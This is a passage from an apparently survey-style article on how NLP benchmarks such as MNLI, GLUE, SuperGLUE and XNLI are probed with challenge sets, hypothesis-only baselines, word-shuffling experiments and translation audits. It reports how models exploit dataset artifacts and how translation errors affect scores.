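| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | an unbroken string of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 and 72 |
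| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 and 58 |

The heuristics are nested. A complete grammatical unit of the premise is also an unbroken string of its words, and any such string contains only words from the premise.

A model might learn these shortcuts because they usually give the right answer in the MNLI training data, as shown by the counts from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* in the last column. When a hypothesis uses only words from the premise, "entailment" is correct 89% of the time. When either of the other two heuristics applies, it is correct about 95% of the time. The 261 counterexamples to lexical overlap make up about one in 1,500 training examples. If they are equally rare in the test data, a model that relies on the shortcut and gets all of them wrong loses about 13 items out of 20,000.

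Even those counterexamples may not stop a model from using the heuristic. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not. A model can classify these correctly by learning another shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means "contradiction", and still rely on word overlap everywhere else.

The rare cases are common in HANS. McCoy and colleagues generated its 30,000 pairs by filling templates with simple words such as "doctor", "actor" and "danced". The heuristics give the right answer for half of the pairs and the wrong answer for the other half. For instance, they are right that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". The two halves need separate scores because a model that always follows the heuristics gets 100% on one half, 0% on the other, and 50% overall.

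BERT came close to that pattern. It answered about 84% of ordinary MNLI items correctly and almost all the HANS pairs where the heuristics work, but it scored far below chance on the pairs where they fail. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the models they tested had adopted the heuristics. When they added HANS-like examples to the MNLI training data, BERT's results improved a great deal. This showed that BERT could learn the distinction, but that MNLI alone had few examples that required it.

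Follow-up work showed that models with nearly the same MNLI score can differ widely in this kind of behaviour. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

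### CheckList, contrast sets and Curriculum

HANS depended on a specific guess about what models were doing wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) offers developers who have no such guess a method called CheckList, which borrows from software testing. The tester makes a grid with skills, such as negation or the handling of names, on one side and three kinds of test on the other. A minimum functionality test uses simple items with known answers, such as asking a sentiment model to classify "The food was not good", which is negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city's name with another. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way. For example, adding an insult to a review should not make its predicted sentiment more positive.

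Invariance and directional tests only compare a model's answers before and after a change, so testers can run them on any text without labels. In a user study, practitioners using CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and the detection of duplicate Quora questions, the last of which is also a GLUE task. They found serious failures in both commercial and leading research models.

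Contrast sets stay closer to the original benchmark. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Artzi and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small changes to existing test items, usually changing the correct answer. For example, SuperGLUE has a question about whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product. Editing the passage to say that PepsiCo bottles the drink would change the answer to yes. A model that got the original right only because it associates Barq's with Coca-Cola would get the edited version wrong. The project covered ten datasets, including BoolQ, and models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items. Because these items keep the topics and style of the originals, unfamiliar sentences are a less likely explanation for the drop.

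In *CURRICULUM*, Chen and Gao (2022) collected datasets for 36 phenomena in eight categories, from word meaning to deduction and common sense, and converted them all to the NLI format. The models they tested included a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, that scored 90.2% on MNLI. They found that models trained on the usual NLI data could not handle many of the phenomena, and that training on more datasets helped with some kinds of reasoning but not with complex ones such as deduction.

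Chen and Gao's main addition is a way to test whether a model fails because its training data lacked the phenomenon or because it cannot learn it. They continued training each model on a small sample of the phenomenon, a step known as inoculation. To check whether the model had learned something general, they trained it on examples of one level of difficulty and tested it on another. Models adapted on 8 of the 36 phenomena (22.2%), including Boolean and conditional logic, and failed on 21 (58.3%), including puns and knowledge about relations between things. A model can therefore improve on a challenge set without learning the skill in a way that carries over to harder examples.

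To measure difficulty, Chen and Gao estimated how much the text of an item helps a model predict its label. They compared the probability a model gives to the correct label when it reads the item with the probability another model gives it when it reads an empty string:

PVI = −log₂ *P*(label | empty string) + log₂ *P*(label | item).

The average over a dataset is measured in bits, and a lower value means a harder dataset. The negation dataset scored 1.13, among the easiest of the 36. Monotonicity was the hardest at −1.57. A negative value means that, on average, the model made worse predictions after reading the sentences than it did without them. Since downward monotonicity often depends on a "not" or a "never", these results suggest that "negation" covers more than one skill. Recognising that "The cat did not sit on the mat" contradicts "The cat sat on the mat" is much easier than working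 out what a negated sentence entails.

### Negation tests from 2020 to 2025

Ordinary NLI data test negation poorly. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found that existing benchmarks contain few negations and that one can often ignore them and still choose the right label. They wrote new pairs in which the negation matters, and the best models of the time struggled with them.

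Later tests are more specific about what a negation applies to. *Thunder-NUBench* (So, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a large language model can tell the negation of a whole sentence from other sentences that resemble it. For example, the negation of "The woman who won the race is Spanish" is "The woman who won the race is not Spanish". "The woman who did not win the race is Spanish" also contains a "not", but it applies only to the clause about the race, so this sentence and the original can both be true. "The woman who won the race was born and raised in Italy and has only an Italian passport" conflicts with the original but makes claims that the negation does not. A model that only detects a "not", or any kind of conflict, will confuse these sentences, although it could often label an ordinary NLI item correctly.

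*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) measures how minimal changes to existing test items affect a model's performance. The changes range from altered letters to differences in grammar, style and dialect. A language model produced the variations and people checked them. The researchers tested both fine-tuned models and large language models on tasks that included sentiment analysis and working out what a pronoun refers to. A change that seriously lowered performance on one task could be harmless on another. Negation caused problems most consistently, lowering performance on most of the tasks.

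These two studies show that trouble with negation persisted after BERT and the fine-tuned systems on the old leaderboards, and still affected large language models in 2025. The models they tested are at least a year older than the best ones of December 2026, so finding out how common the problem is in the strongest current models would require running the same tests on them.

### Are the sentences too artificial?

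People rarely write sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", so a model could fail on thousands of them and still serve its users well. Wang and colleagues did not expect scores on their hand-picked diagnostic examples to reflect a model's overall performance or its usefulness in applications. Declerck and colleagues warn that examples people write to defeat a model can overemphasise rare events, and that the writers may concentrate on a few of that model's peculiarities.

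The objection is right about error rates. A model that gets 90% of the misleading HANS pairs wrong may misread fewer than 1% of the sentences in a company's email. Estimating that rate requires measuring how often the construction occurs in the email and testing the model on real examples of it.

The objection that these test sets are unrepresentative is weaker against claims about ability. "The doctor was paid by the actor" is an ordinary passive sentence, and a model that cannot tell from it who paid whom lacks a basic part of English grammar, whatever its MNLI score. A representative sample would hardly reveal this, since fewer than one in a thousand MNLI training examples go against the overlap heuristic. MNLI is not a sample of natural language use either, because crowdworkers wrote its hypotheses on request, one for each label. Wang and colleagues note that NLI has no natural distribution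 of inputs for a test to match.

The test sets also differ in how artificial their sentences are. HANS builds its sentences from templates, the GLUE diagnostic set starts from real sentences, and contrast sets change only a few words in existing benchmark items. Models lost points on all three, so strange vocabulary or stilted phrasing cannot fully explain the losses.

Failure on a challenge set is stronger evidence than success. A model that gets nearly all the subject-object swaps wrong does not reliably use word order to work out who did what. But a perfect score could mean either that the model learned the grammar or that it trained on sentences from the same templates. To tell these apart, a tester needs new sentences with the same structure, preferably longer or more complicated than any in the published set.

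## Experiments that remove or scramble the input

A challenge set adds new items to test one skill. Researchers can also remove information from a benchmark's existing items, such as the premise, the word order or all the nouns. If a model still gives the right label without the information a skill needs, the item did not test that skill. For example, the alphabetical list "actor, doctor, paid, the, the" doesn't show who paid whom, so an item that a model can answer from such a list does not test whether it uses word order to work out who did what. A single right answer may be luck, so these experiments compare accuracy over many altered items with the accuracy of guessing.

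### Predicting the label from the hypothesis alone

An NLI label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so a model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested this in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), using MNLI and its predecessor SNLI (the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus), whose premises are photo captions. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict the labels from the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% of SNLI and 53.9% of MNLI right, while always giving the most common label would have scored 34.3% and 35.4%.

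The classifier was exploiting artifacts, accidental patterns in a dataset that let a model guess the label without the intended skill. Gururangan and colleagues write that artifacts are enough to classify more than half of MNLI, but this includes items the classifier would get right by guessing. Suppose it finds a reliable cue in a share *c* of the items and gives the most common label for the rest. Then *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.354 = 0.539, so *c* is about 0.29. By this rough estimate, the hypothesis alone is enough to determine the label in about 29% of MNLI items, and the same calculation gives 50% for SNLI.

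The cues come from time-saving habits that crowdworkers developed when they had to write a hypothesis for each label. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks who is talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"), the neutral one adds a purpose (she is helping to provide for her family), and the contradiction contains "not". Across SNLI, words like "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, and "because" and "favorite" point to neutral. "Nobody" points to contradiction, as does "sleeping", because a sleeping person cannot be doing most of the activities in the photos. "Cat" also points to contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

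The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example was a caption about two dogs running through a field, with the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" and a neutral one in which puppies run "to catch a stick". Length is also a cue, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral. No single word identifies the label of many hypotheses, because the words most strongly associated with a label are fairly rare. XNLI's English hypotheses were collected with the same procedure, so its translations may contain similar cues.

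In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a neural network. The network clearly beat always guessing the most common label on six of them. Its largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets for which people had written hypotheses to fit a label. It did no better than this baseline on a set of pronoun problems in the same format as GLUE's WNLI.

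The network succeeded for different reasons on different datasets. In one, a program had made hypotheses by swapping single words, and many of the non-entailed ones were ungrammatical, such as "That is the way the system creations", so the network could do well by judging grammar. In another, it correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which takes only general knowledge. Poliak and colleagues treat reliance on such knowledge as a different kind of bias, since knowledge of the world is part of understanding language. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) points out that a good score on partial input suggests that cues exist but does not reveal what they are.

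### Do models ignore the premise when they have it?

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into those that fastText got right ("easy") and those it got wrong ("hard"). DIIN, one of the best NLI models of the time, scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. But fastText scores zero on the hard items by definition, so DIIN must also have used a good deal of information that fastText did not, most likely from the premise.

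A more direct test is to change the premise and see whether the model's answer changes. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) started with items that a model could answer from the hypothesis alone or by treating the text as an unordered collection of words. They then rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. In one SNLI item, the original premise describes a girl walking an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding her ox in a desert is a contradiction. The new premise puts her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which makes the hypothesis true.

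When the premise of an SNLI item is edited so that the correct label changes, a model that ignores the premise will keep giving the old label. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI pairs, gave the new label for about 73% of 300 edited items, compared with 16% for a model that used only short strings of words. RoBERTa therefore used the premise most of the time, but not always. Its accuracy was 91% on the ordinary test set, but only 42% on edited items whose label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs" because they show that a model could be ignoring the premise but do not prove that it is. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the test to more tasks and to few-shot prompting, and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

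A low hypothesis-only score does not prove that a dataset is free of artifacts either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. Only the two words together identify the label, so a model that sees one sentence gains nothing from them, while a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. The overlap shortcut that HANS tests is a naturally occurring example, because a model must see both sentences to detect that they share words.

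*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to train NLI models to depend less on artifacts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which studies AI judges that look for the error in another system's work, repeats the warning that models may not use a cue that is present in the data. To test whether they do, it moves the cue and leaves the error in place, so only the cue can explain a change in the judge's answer.

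### Shuffling the words

The best-known word-order experiment on GLUE is *Out of Order*, in which Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT and two related encoders, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on seven GLUE tasks. For each model, they selected development items that it had answered correctly, with equal numbers of both labels on the six two-label tasks. They then randomly shuffled the words of one sentence in each item, leaving the other text intact in tasks with two texts.

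Accuracy on the selected items is 100% before shuffling. If a task with two equally common labels depended entirely on word order, shuffling should reduce it to 50%. Pham and colleagues turned this into a sensitivity score:

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − *b*),

where *p* is the accuracy after shuffling and *b* the accuracy of guessing, here 50. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed nothing, and a score of 1 that it reduced the models to guessing. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question, accuracy after shuffling the question was 89.42%, so the score is (100 − 89.42) / 50 = 0.21.

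| Task | Shuffled text | Still correct, all words shuffled (%) | Still correct, two nouns swapped (%) | Sensitivity to shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | the sentence | 50.7 | 71.8 | 0.99 |
| RTE | the hypothesis | 75.7 | 85.9 | 0.49 |
| QQP | the first question | 83.2 | 86.9 | 0.34 |
| MRPC | the first sentence | 83.9 | 96.5 | 0.32 |
| SST-2 | the sentence | 84.0 | 97.8 | 0.32 |
| QNLI | the question | 89.4 | 94.3 | 0.21 |

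On five of the six tasks with labels, between 75% and 90% of the correct predictions stayed the same after shuffling. On STS-B, the seventh task, which has a similarity score instead of a label, the correlation with human ratings fell only from 89.7 to 87.8. CoLA was the exception because the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and shuffling usually makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical. The models rightly classified almost every shuffled sentence as unacceptable. Their accuracy against the original labels was about 50%, because half of the original sentences were unacceptable.

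Pham and colleagues estimate that a model could correctly predict at least 65% of the labels in the other five tasks with one sentence shuffled. The models' average accuracy on these tasks was 86.35%, and at least 75% of their correct answers stayed correct after shuffling, which gives 0.8635 × 0.75, or about 65%. Using the average of 83% instead of the lowest share gives about 72%. Both figures are less impressive given that guessing between two equally common labels gets 50% right.

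SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, gives the clearest evidence of how the models managed this. Pham and colleagues used a method that estimates how much each word contributes to a prediction. When the most important word was positive, such as "thrilling", the review was always positive, and when it was negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. The most important word alone is enough to classify at least 60% of the development set.

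On QNLI, the models matched words between the question and the passage. One passage says that Phillips managed the Apollo programme from January 1964 until the first manned landing. RoBERTa classified this passage as answering the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", in which the experimenters had swapped the two names. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, which relate words to one another, and 15 of them specialised in finding similar words in the two texts. Switching off those 15 cut accuracy on the selected items from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97.0%.

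Pham and colleagues also made RoBERTa more sensitive to word order by first training it to recognise sentences in which two words had been swapped. Its sensitivity scores rose by roughly half on SST-2 and nearly doubled on RTE and QNLI. Its average accuracy on the ordinary tasks barely changed, rising by about one point on RTE and by less than 0.2 points on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, and falling by 0.3 points on SST-2. Two models can therefore have almost the same GLUE score but differ greatly in how they respond to word order.

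### Deleting every noun or verb

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, removed one word class at a time from the data for eight GLUE tasks. They tested eight classes, including nouns, verbs, adjectives and pronouns, and removed each from the training data, the test data or both, for a total of 192 experiments, all with RoBERTa. Without its nouns, the film review "An unclassifiably awful study in self - and audience-abuse" becomes "an unclassifiably awful in - and".

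Deleting nouns from the training data lowered scores only slightly on most tasks. On MNLI, a model fine-tuned without nouns scored 85.6% on normal test items, compared with 87.9% for one trained on intact sentences. Deleting nouns from the test data lowered scores more, but accuracy stayed well above chance on MNLI (72.9%) and was still 82.4% on MRPC and 87.3% on SST-2. Deleting verbs from the test data usually had a smaller effect. CoLA scores again fell sharply, as expected for a grammar test, and deleting nouns from the STS-B test data reduced the correlation from 90.1 to 56.1.

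Deleting a word does not always remove the information it carried, because the remaining words often contain enough clues. "Awful" still marks the review as negative. In 76% of the noun-free MRPC pairs that RoBERTa judged correctly, the two sentences still shared a pair of words or phrases with similar meanings. RoBERTa may also have filled some of the gaps, because it was originally trained to guess hidden words. When Talman and colleagues hid a noun in an MRPC sentence that had lost all its other nouns, RoBERTa guessed it 14.7% of the time, compared with 31.1% for verbs.

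### Models that learned from shuffled text

The experiments so far alter only the task data, and their models had already read billions of words in normal order. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead trained a RoBERTa model from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within each sentence, then fine-tuned it on unshuffled task data. On six GLUE tasks and PAWS, the paraphrase test that SuperGLUE's designers had rejected, it scored only 3.3 points lower on average than a model trained on normal text. They argued that pretraining helps mostly by teaching a model which words often occur together.

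Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) replied in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* that the shuffled model had learned something about word order. A simple classifier given the model's internal representations of two words from a normal sentence could tell which came first 65% to 72% of the time, compared with 80% to 82% for the ordinary model. The classifier did little better than guessing when given representations from a model with no information about word positions.

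Some information about word order survived the shuffling. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before the tokenizer split them, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together in the right order. In short sentences, some neighbouring words also end up side by side again by chance. Ravishankar and colleagues found traces of order even after shuffling the pieces themselves, because sentences of different lengths tend to contain different words.

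They also fine-tuned the same models on SuperGLUE and on WinoGrande, a larger set of pronoun problems. The table combines results from both studies. The last column is for a model that has no information about word positions. CB, MultiRC and ReCoRD scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy.

| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining | Loss | No word positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 82.6 | 3.4 | 63.4 |
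| QNLI | 92.5 | 89.1 | 3.4 | 77.6 |
| RTE | 73.6 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 54.8 |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 89.7 | 4.8 | 57.2 |
| MultiRC | 67.8 | 66.2 | 1.6 | 52.8 |
| COPA | 61.6 | 59.7 | 1.9 | 55.6 |
| WiC | 67.4 | 63.0 | 4.4 | 55.4 |
| BoolQ | 77.6 | 72.4 | 5.2 | 66.0 |
| WinoGrande | 62.9 | 55.7 | 7.2 | 52.7 |
| CB | 88.2 | 79.7 | 8.5 | 63.5 |
| WSC | 73.5 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 63.1 |
| ReCoRD | 73.5 | 61.1 | 12.4 | 23.8 |

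Ravishankar and colleagues report a mean loss of 8.1 points on SuperGLUE, compared with 3.3 on GLUE. The 8.1 figure leaves out MultiRC and COPA, where the loss was small, and includes WinoGrande, which is not part of SuperGLUE. The mean over the seven SuperGLUE tasks in the table is 6.4 points, still about twice the loss on GLUE. COPA's small loss is weak evidence that the task does not need word order, because even the normal model was only 11.6 points above guessing.

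The large loss on WSC makes sense. One sentence of this type is "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out that "he" is Sid, a reader must know who explained the theory to whom, and word order conveys that in English.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Sinha and colleagues accept that a model can learn word order during fine-tuning. When they shuffled the fine-tuning data too, accuracy on normal test items dropped noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI. But they argue that a model does not need to have learned word order before fine-tuning to do well on GLUE, and Ravishankar and colleagues' results do not contradict this.

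Another of Sinha and colleagues' results may matter more for judging GLUE. Before fine-tuning, they tested whether the models preferred the right form of a verb when another noun stands between it and its subject, as in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled one 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second grammar test, the score dropped from 88.1% to 70.7%, but on a third, which replaced the original words with random ones, the models scored almost the same. Fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage, but the shuffled model ended up only a few points behind on GLUE despite its poor grammar at the start.

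### How much meaning does shuffling destroy?

People can often work out what a jumbled sentence meant, so Pham and colleagues are too strict in assuming that a system with real understanding would reject a shuffled sentence or do no better than chance on it. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) treats this tolerance of jumbled word order as something language models share with human readers.

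*Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a sentence's original word order can be recovered after shuffling. A program starts with the words in random order, cuts the sentence into a few pieces and rearranges them. It keeps the new order if GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigns it a higher probability, and repeats the process until new rearrangements stop raising the probability.

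They then tested fine-tuned BERT models on three versions of GLUE's development data. On MNLI, accuracy was 83.7% with the original sentences, 65.5% with the words in random order and 79.4% with the order that the program had inferred. On QNLI, the figures were 90.7%, 74.8% and 86.4%. So BERT needs a sensible word order, but a program can usually infer one from the words alone. Random order also lowered accuracy more here than in Pham and colleagues' experiment, at least partly because both texts in each pair were shuffled.

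Whitammer and colleagues conclude that rearranging the words of an English sentence rarely changes its meaning substantially, but their human ratings support this only for short sentences. Three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with the program's versions. For sentences of fewer than 20 words, more than half of the versions had a similar or identical meaning, but the share dropped sharply for longer ones. In one original sentence, Mao Zedong's essay furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin, while in the program's version, Marx and Lenin's essay furthered a thesis of Mao's.

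Whether the order is recoverable depends on the sentence. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, contrast "Sam throws the rock" with "Sam beats John". A rock cannot throw Sam, so the words settle the order of the first sentence, but John could equally well have beaten Sam. A model they trained to unscramble sentences restored 94.8% of the first type and 50.6% of the second. To measure recoverability for any sentence *s* and shuffled version *t*, they used

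PMI = log₂ [*q*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)],

where *q* is the probability that the unscrambling model gives to the original sentence, and *p* is the probability of that sentence according to a language model that has not seen the shuffled words. A high value means that the words largely determine their order.

RoBERTa tended to keep its answer after shuffling when recoverability was high. The overall effect is uncertain because its estimated range just includes zero, but it clearly differed between tasks. Recoverability made almost no difference on SST-2 and MRPC but a large difference on BoolQ and COPA. This helps explain why shuffling does so little harm on some GLUE tasks, where either the label does not depend on word order or the other words make the order obvious.

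A model that answers a shuffled item correctly may treat all text as an unordered collection of words, or it may use word order when it is available and rely on other clues when it is not. Either way, the item is a poor test of whether the model uses word order. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires intact sentences in which only word order decides the answer, such as the HANS examples that swap subject and object.

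These results are mostly about English, which marks subjects and objects mainly by word order. Russian marks them largely with word endings, so a shuffled Russian sentence is more likely to keep its meaning, and shuffling XNLI's Russian items would be a weaker test. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) addresses this problem for two older multilingual encoders, mBERT and XLM-R. It scrambles sentences in five languages and reduces words to their dictionary forms, which removes the endings.

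### Large prompted models

The classifiers in the GLUE experiments are small encoders from around 2019, fine-tuned for one task at a time. Studies of prompted large language models from 2025 and 2026 approach word order differently, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

*The Order Effect* (2025) changed the order of the input, for example the answer options of a multiple-choice question, on tasks that included MRPC. Accuracy almost always fell, even for the strongest models tested, although the order of the options should not have mattered. Pham and colleagues found the opposite fault in their encoders, which often kept an answer when the order of the words should have mattered.

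*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the words of a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Models then had to extract the answer to a problem from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. Accuracy was between 62% and 90% with the words shuffled, but below 3% when random words replaced them. Word order is therefore not essential for finding an answer in a text, though finding an answer may be much easier than following the argument that leads to it.

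*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) asked models to put scrambled fixed expressions back in order. It used fixed expressions because they have one conventional order, while an ordinary shuffled sentence can have several good solutions. People can often restore the order, but the models often failed even when they correctly explained what the expression meant. A test of meaning alone would have missed this failure.

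## Audits of translations, labels and human baselines

Researchers who test models with challenge sets and scrambled inputs assume that the benchmark's labels are correct. Others have checked the benchmarks themselves by relabelling translated items, looking for wrong labels, and working out where the human baselines came from.

### XNLI's copied labels

Conneau and colleagues hired translators for XNLI and had them translate the premises and hypotheses separately, to keep them from adding context that the English hypotheses lacked. The researchers chose not to collect new hypotheses in each language because speakers of different languages might interpret the writing instructions differently.

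To check whether the English labels still fitted the translations, two bilingual annotators each relabelled 100 examples in English and 100 in French. Their labels matched the existing English labels for 85% of the English examples and 83% of the French ones, and Conneau and colleagues concluded that translation had preserved the relation between the sentences. They found one error in the Chinese data, where the translator rendered "upright" as "sitting upright". In English, "upright" followed from "standing", so the translation turned an entailment into a contradiction. They had difficulty finding such cases and took this as a sign that the errors were rare.

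This is weak evidence for 14 languages. With 200 judgements per language, a difference of 2 points has a standard error of nearly 4 points. Good translators from English are also probably easier to find for French than for Urdu or Swahili. Agrawal, Fazili and Jyothi (2024) later repeated the check in *Translation Errors Significantly Impact Low-Resource Languages in Cross-Lingual Learning*, asking native speakers to relabel 200 items each in English, Hindi and Urdu. In *Myanmar XNLI*, Htet and Dras (2025) extended the corpus to Burmese and had four bilingual annotators relabel samples in English and Burmese.

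| Study | Labels recovered in English | Labels recovered after translation | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | 85% | French, 83% | 2 |
| Htet and Dras | 71.25% | Burmese, 63.25% | 8 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 90.5% | Hindi, 66.5% | 24 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 90.5% | Urdu, 60% | 30.5 |

The English figures vary a good deal, so the annotators clearly differed between studies, and the loss within each study is more informative than the percentages. Much of the loss in Hindi and Urdu seems to come from XNLI's human translations, although careless annotators could also explain some of it. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the human translations with output from Google Translate, annotators recovered 80% of the labels in Hindi and 71% in Urdu.

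In one Urdu item, the English premise describes "a pretty scary day" and the hypothesis calls it relaxing, so the label is contradiction. The Urdu premise describes a beautiful day, apparently because the translator misread "pretty". A beautiful day may or may not be relaxing, so a model that answers "neutral" is right about the Urdu sentences but is marked wrong. The first Burmese translators made similar mistakes, such as translating "Scotches on the rocks" word for word and tending to read "Indians" as people from India even where the text could mean Native Americans. Htet and Dras brought in more experienced translators to correct such errors.

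Translation does not always do this much damage. *Data and Representation for Turkish Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that experts judged the labels of 94% of machine-translated SNLI test pairs to be consistent with the originals. However, SNLI's photo captions are simpler than most of XNLI's sentences, and the experts answered a different question from the annotators in the table. *XNLI 2.0* (2023) retranslated the XNLI corpus to address mistranslations.

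### How translation shifts the scores

Even a correct translation can change how hard an item is. In one XNLI item, the premise "You don't have to stay there" entails the hypothesis "You can leave", and both contain the word "you". The French version uses the polite "vous" in the premise and the familiar "tu" in the hypothesis, so the two sentences have no word in common. HANS showed that models trained on MNLI tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment, so they may miss the entailment in the French version.

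*Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) found this pattern across XNLI. Each label is correct for a third of the items. XLM-R, a multilingual encoder fine-tuned on English MNLI, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English items but only 27.0% of the items in the other languages, where it chose "neutral" too often. When the researchers adjusted the model so that each label came up equally often, its average accuracy rose from 81.0% to 82.4%, although the adjustment did not improve its knowledge of any of the languages.

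They also fine-tuned XLM-R on English data machine-translated into Finnish and back. Accuracy on the English items fell from 90.4% to 89.5%, but the average over all 15 languages rose to 83.2%. Fine-tuning on the Finnish translations gave an average of 83.4%, although Finnish is not an XNLI language. The model apparently benefited from training on translated text, whatever the language.

The clearest result comes from translating in the opposite direction. Artetxe and colleagues asked Spanish speakers to write hypotheses for Spanish premises, then had professionals translate the pairs into English. XLM-R, fine-tuned on English, scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals and 77.5% on the English translations. If the gap between languages came only from skills that failed to transfer from English, the model should have done better on the English version. They concluded that XNLI had exaggerated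 the gap between English and other languages.

Agrawal and colleagues' results suggest how much translation errors can lower XNLI scores. Their version of XLM-R scored 89.3% in English and 74.0% on XNLI's Urdu items, a gap of 15.3 points. On Urdu items produced by Google Translate, it scored 81.8%, which cut the gap to 7.5 points. The same change added only 1.1 points for Spanish. Fewer translation errors may explain only part of these gains, because machine translation is often more literal and may preserve more of the word overlap that models rely on.

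A model's XNLI score can also rise while the model gets worse at specific skills. Artetxe and colleagues found that training RoBERTa on back-translated data raised its average on XNLI items translated into English from 77.7% to 82.3%. On the NLI Stress Tests, a collection of English challenge items, the same training made RoBERTa less easily misled by shared words, but its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 56.6% on antonyms and from 65.7% to 57.2% on numerical reasoning.

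Artetxe and colleagues admit that "artifact" is a debatable word for translation's effect here. The high word overlap in English entailments comes from how crowdworkers happened to write them, and translation partly removes it. Other accidental patterns remain after translation. Conneau and colleagues found that in all 15 languages, a word for "no", "not" or "never" is one of the two strongest cues for contradiction.

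### What a translated English test leaves out

XNLI's hypotheses were written in English and then translated, so they test distinctions that English doesn't make only by accident. A French writer could write a hypothesis about how well two people know each other that depends on whether the premise uses "tu" or "vous", but a translator working from "you" has no reason to. Basque auxiliary verbs mark the person and number of the subject, the direct object and the indirect object. Testing whether a model understands them requires pairs in which only the auxiliary shows who gave what to whom. A translated item may contain such a verb, but its label need not depend on it.

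Translation can also remove difficulties of script and spelling. Burmese has no spaces between words, and writers spell foreign names in several ways. In the first version of Myanmar XNLI, the same name could appear with different spellings in premise and hypothesis, so Htet and Dras asked translators to leave unfamiliar names in English letters. This makes the labels more reliable, but the test no longer measures whether a model can recognise two Burmese spellings of one name, as it must in ordinary Burmese text. Even in the final version, the expert translators rated 52% of the Burmese sentences as perfect and another 40% as correct in meaning but somewhat unnatural. Conneau and colleagues themselves list cultural differences among the things XNLI does not capture. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) argues more broadly that too many language resources start from English and reach other languages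 by translation.

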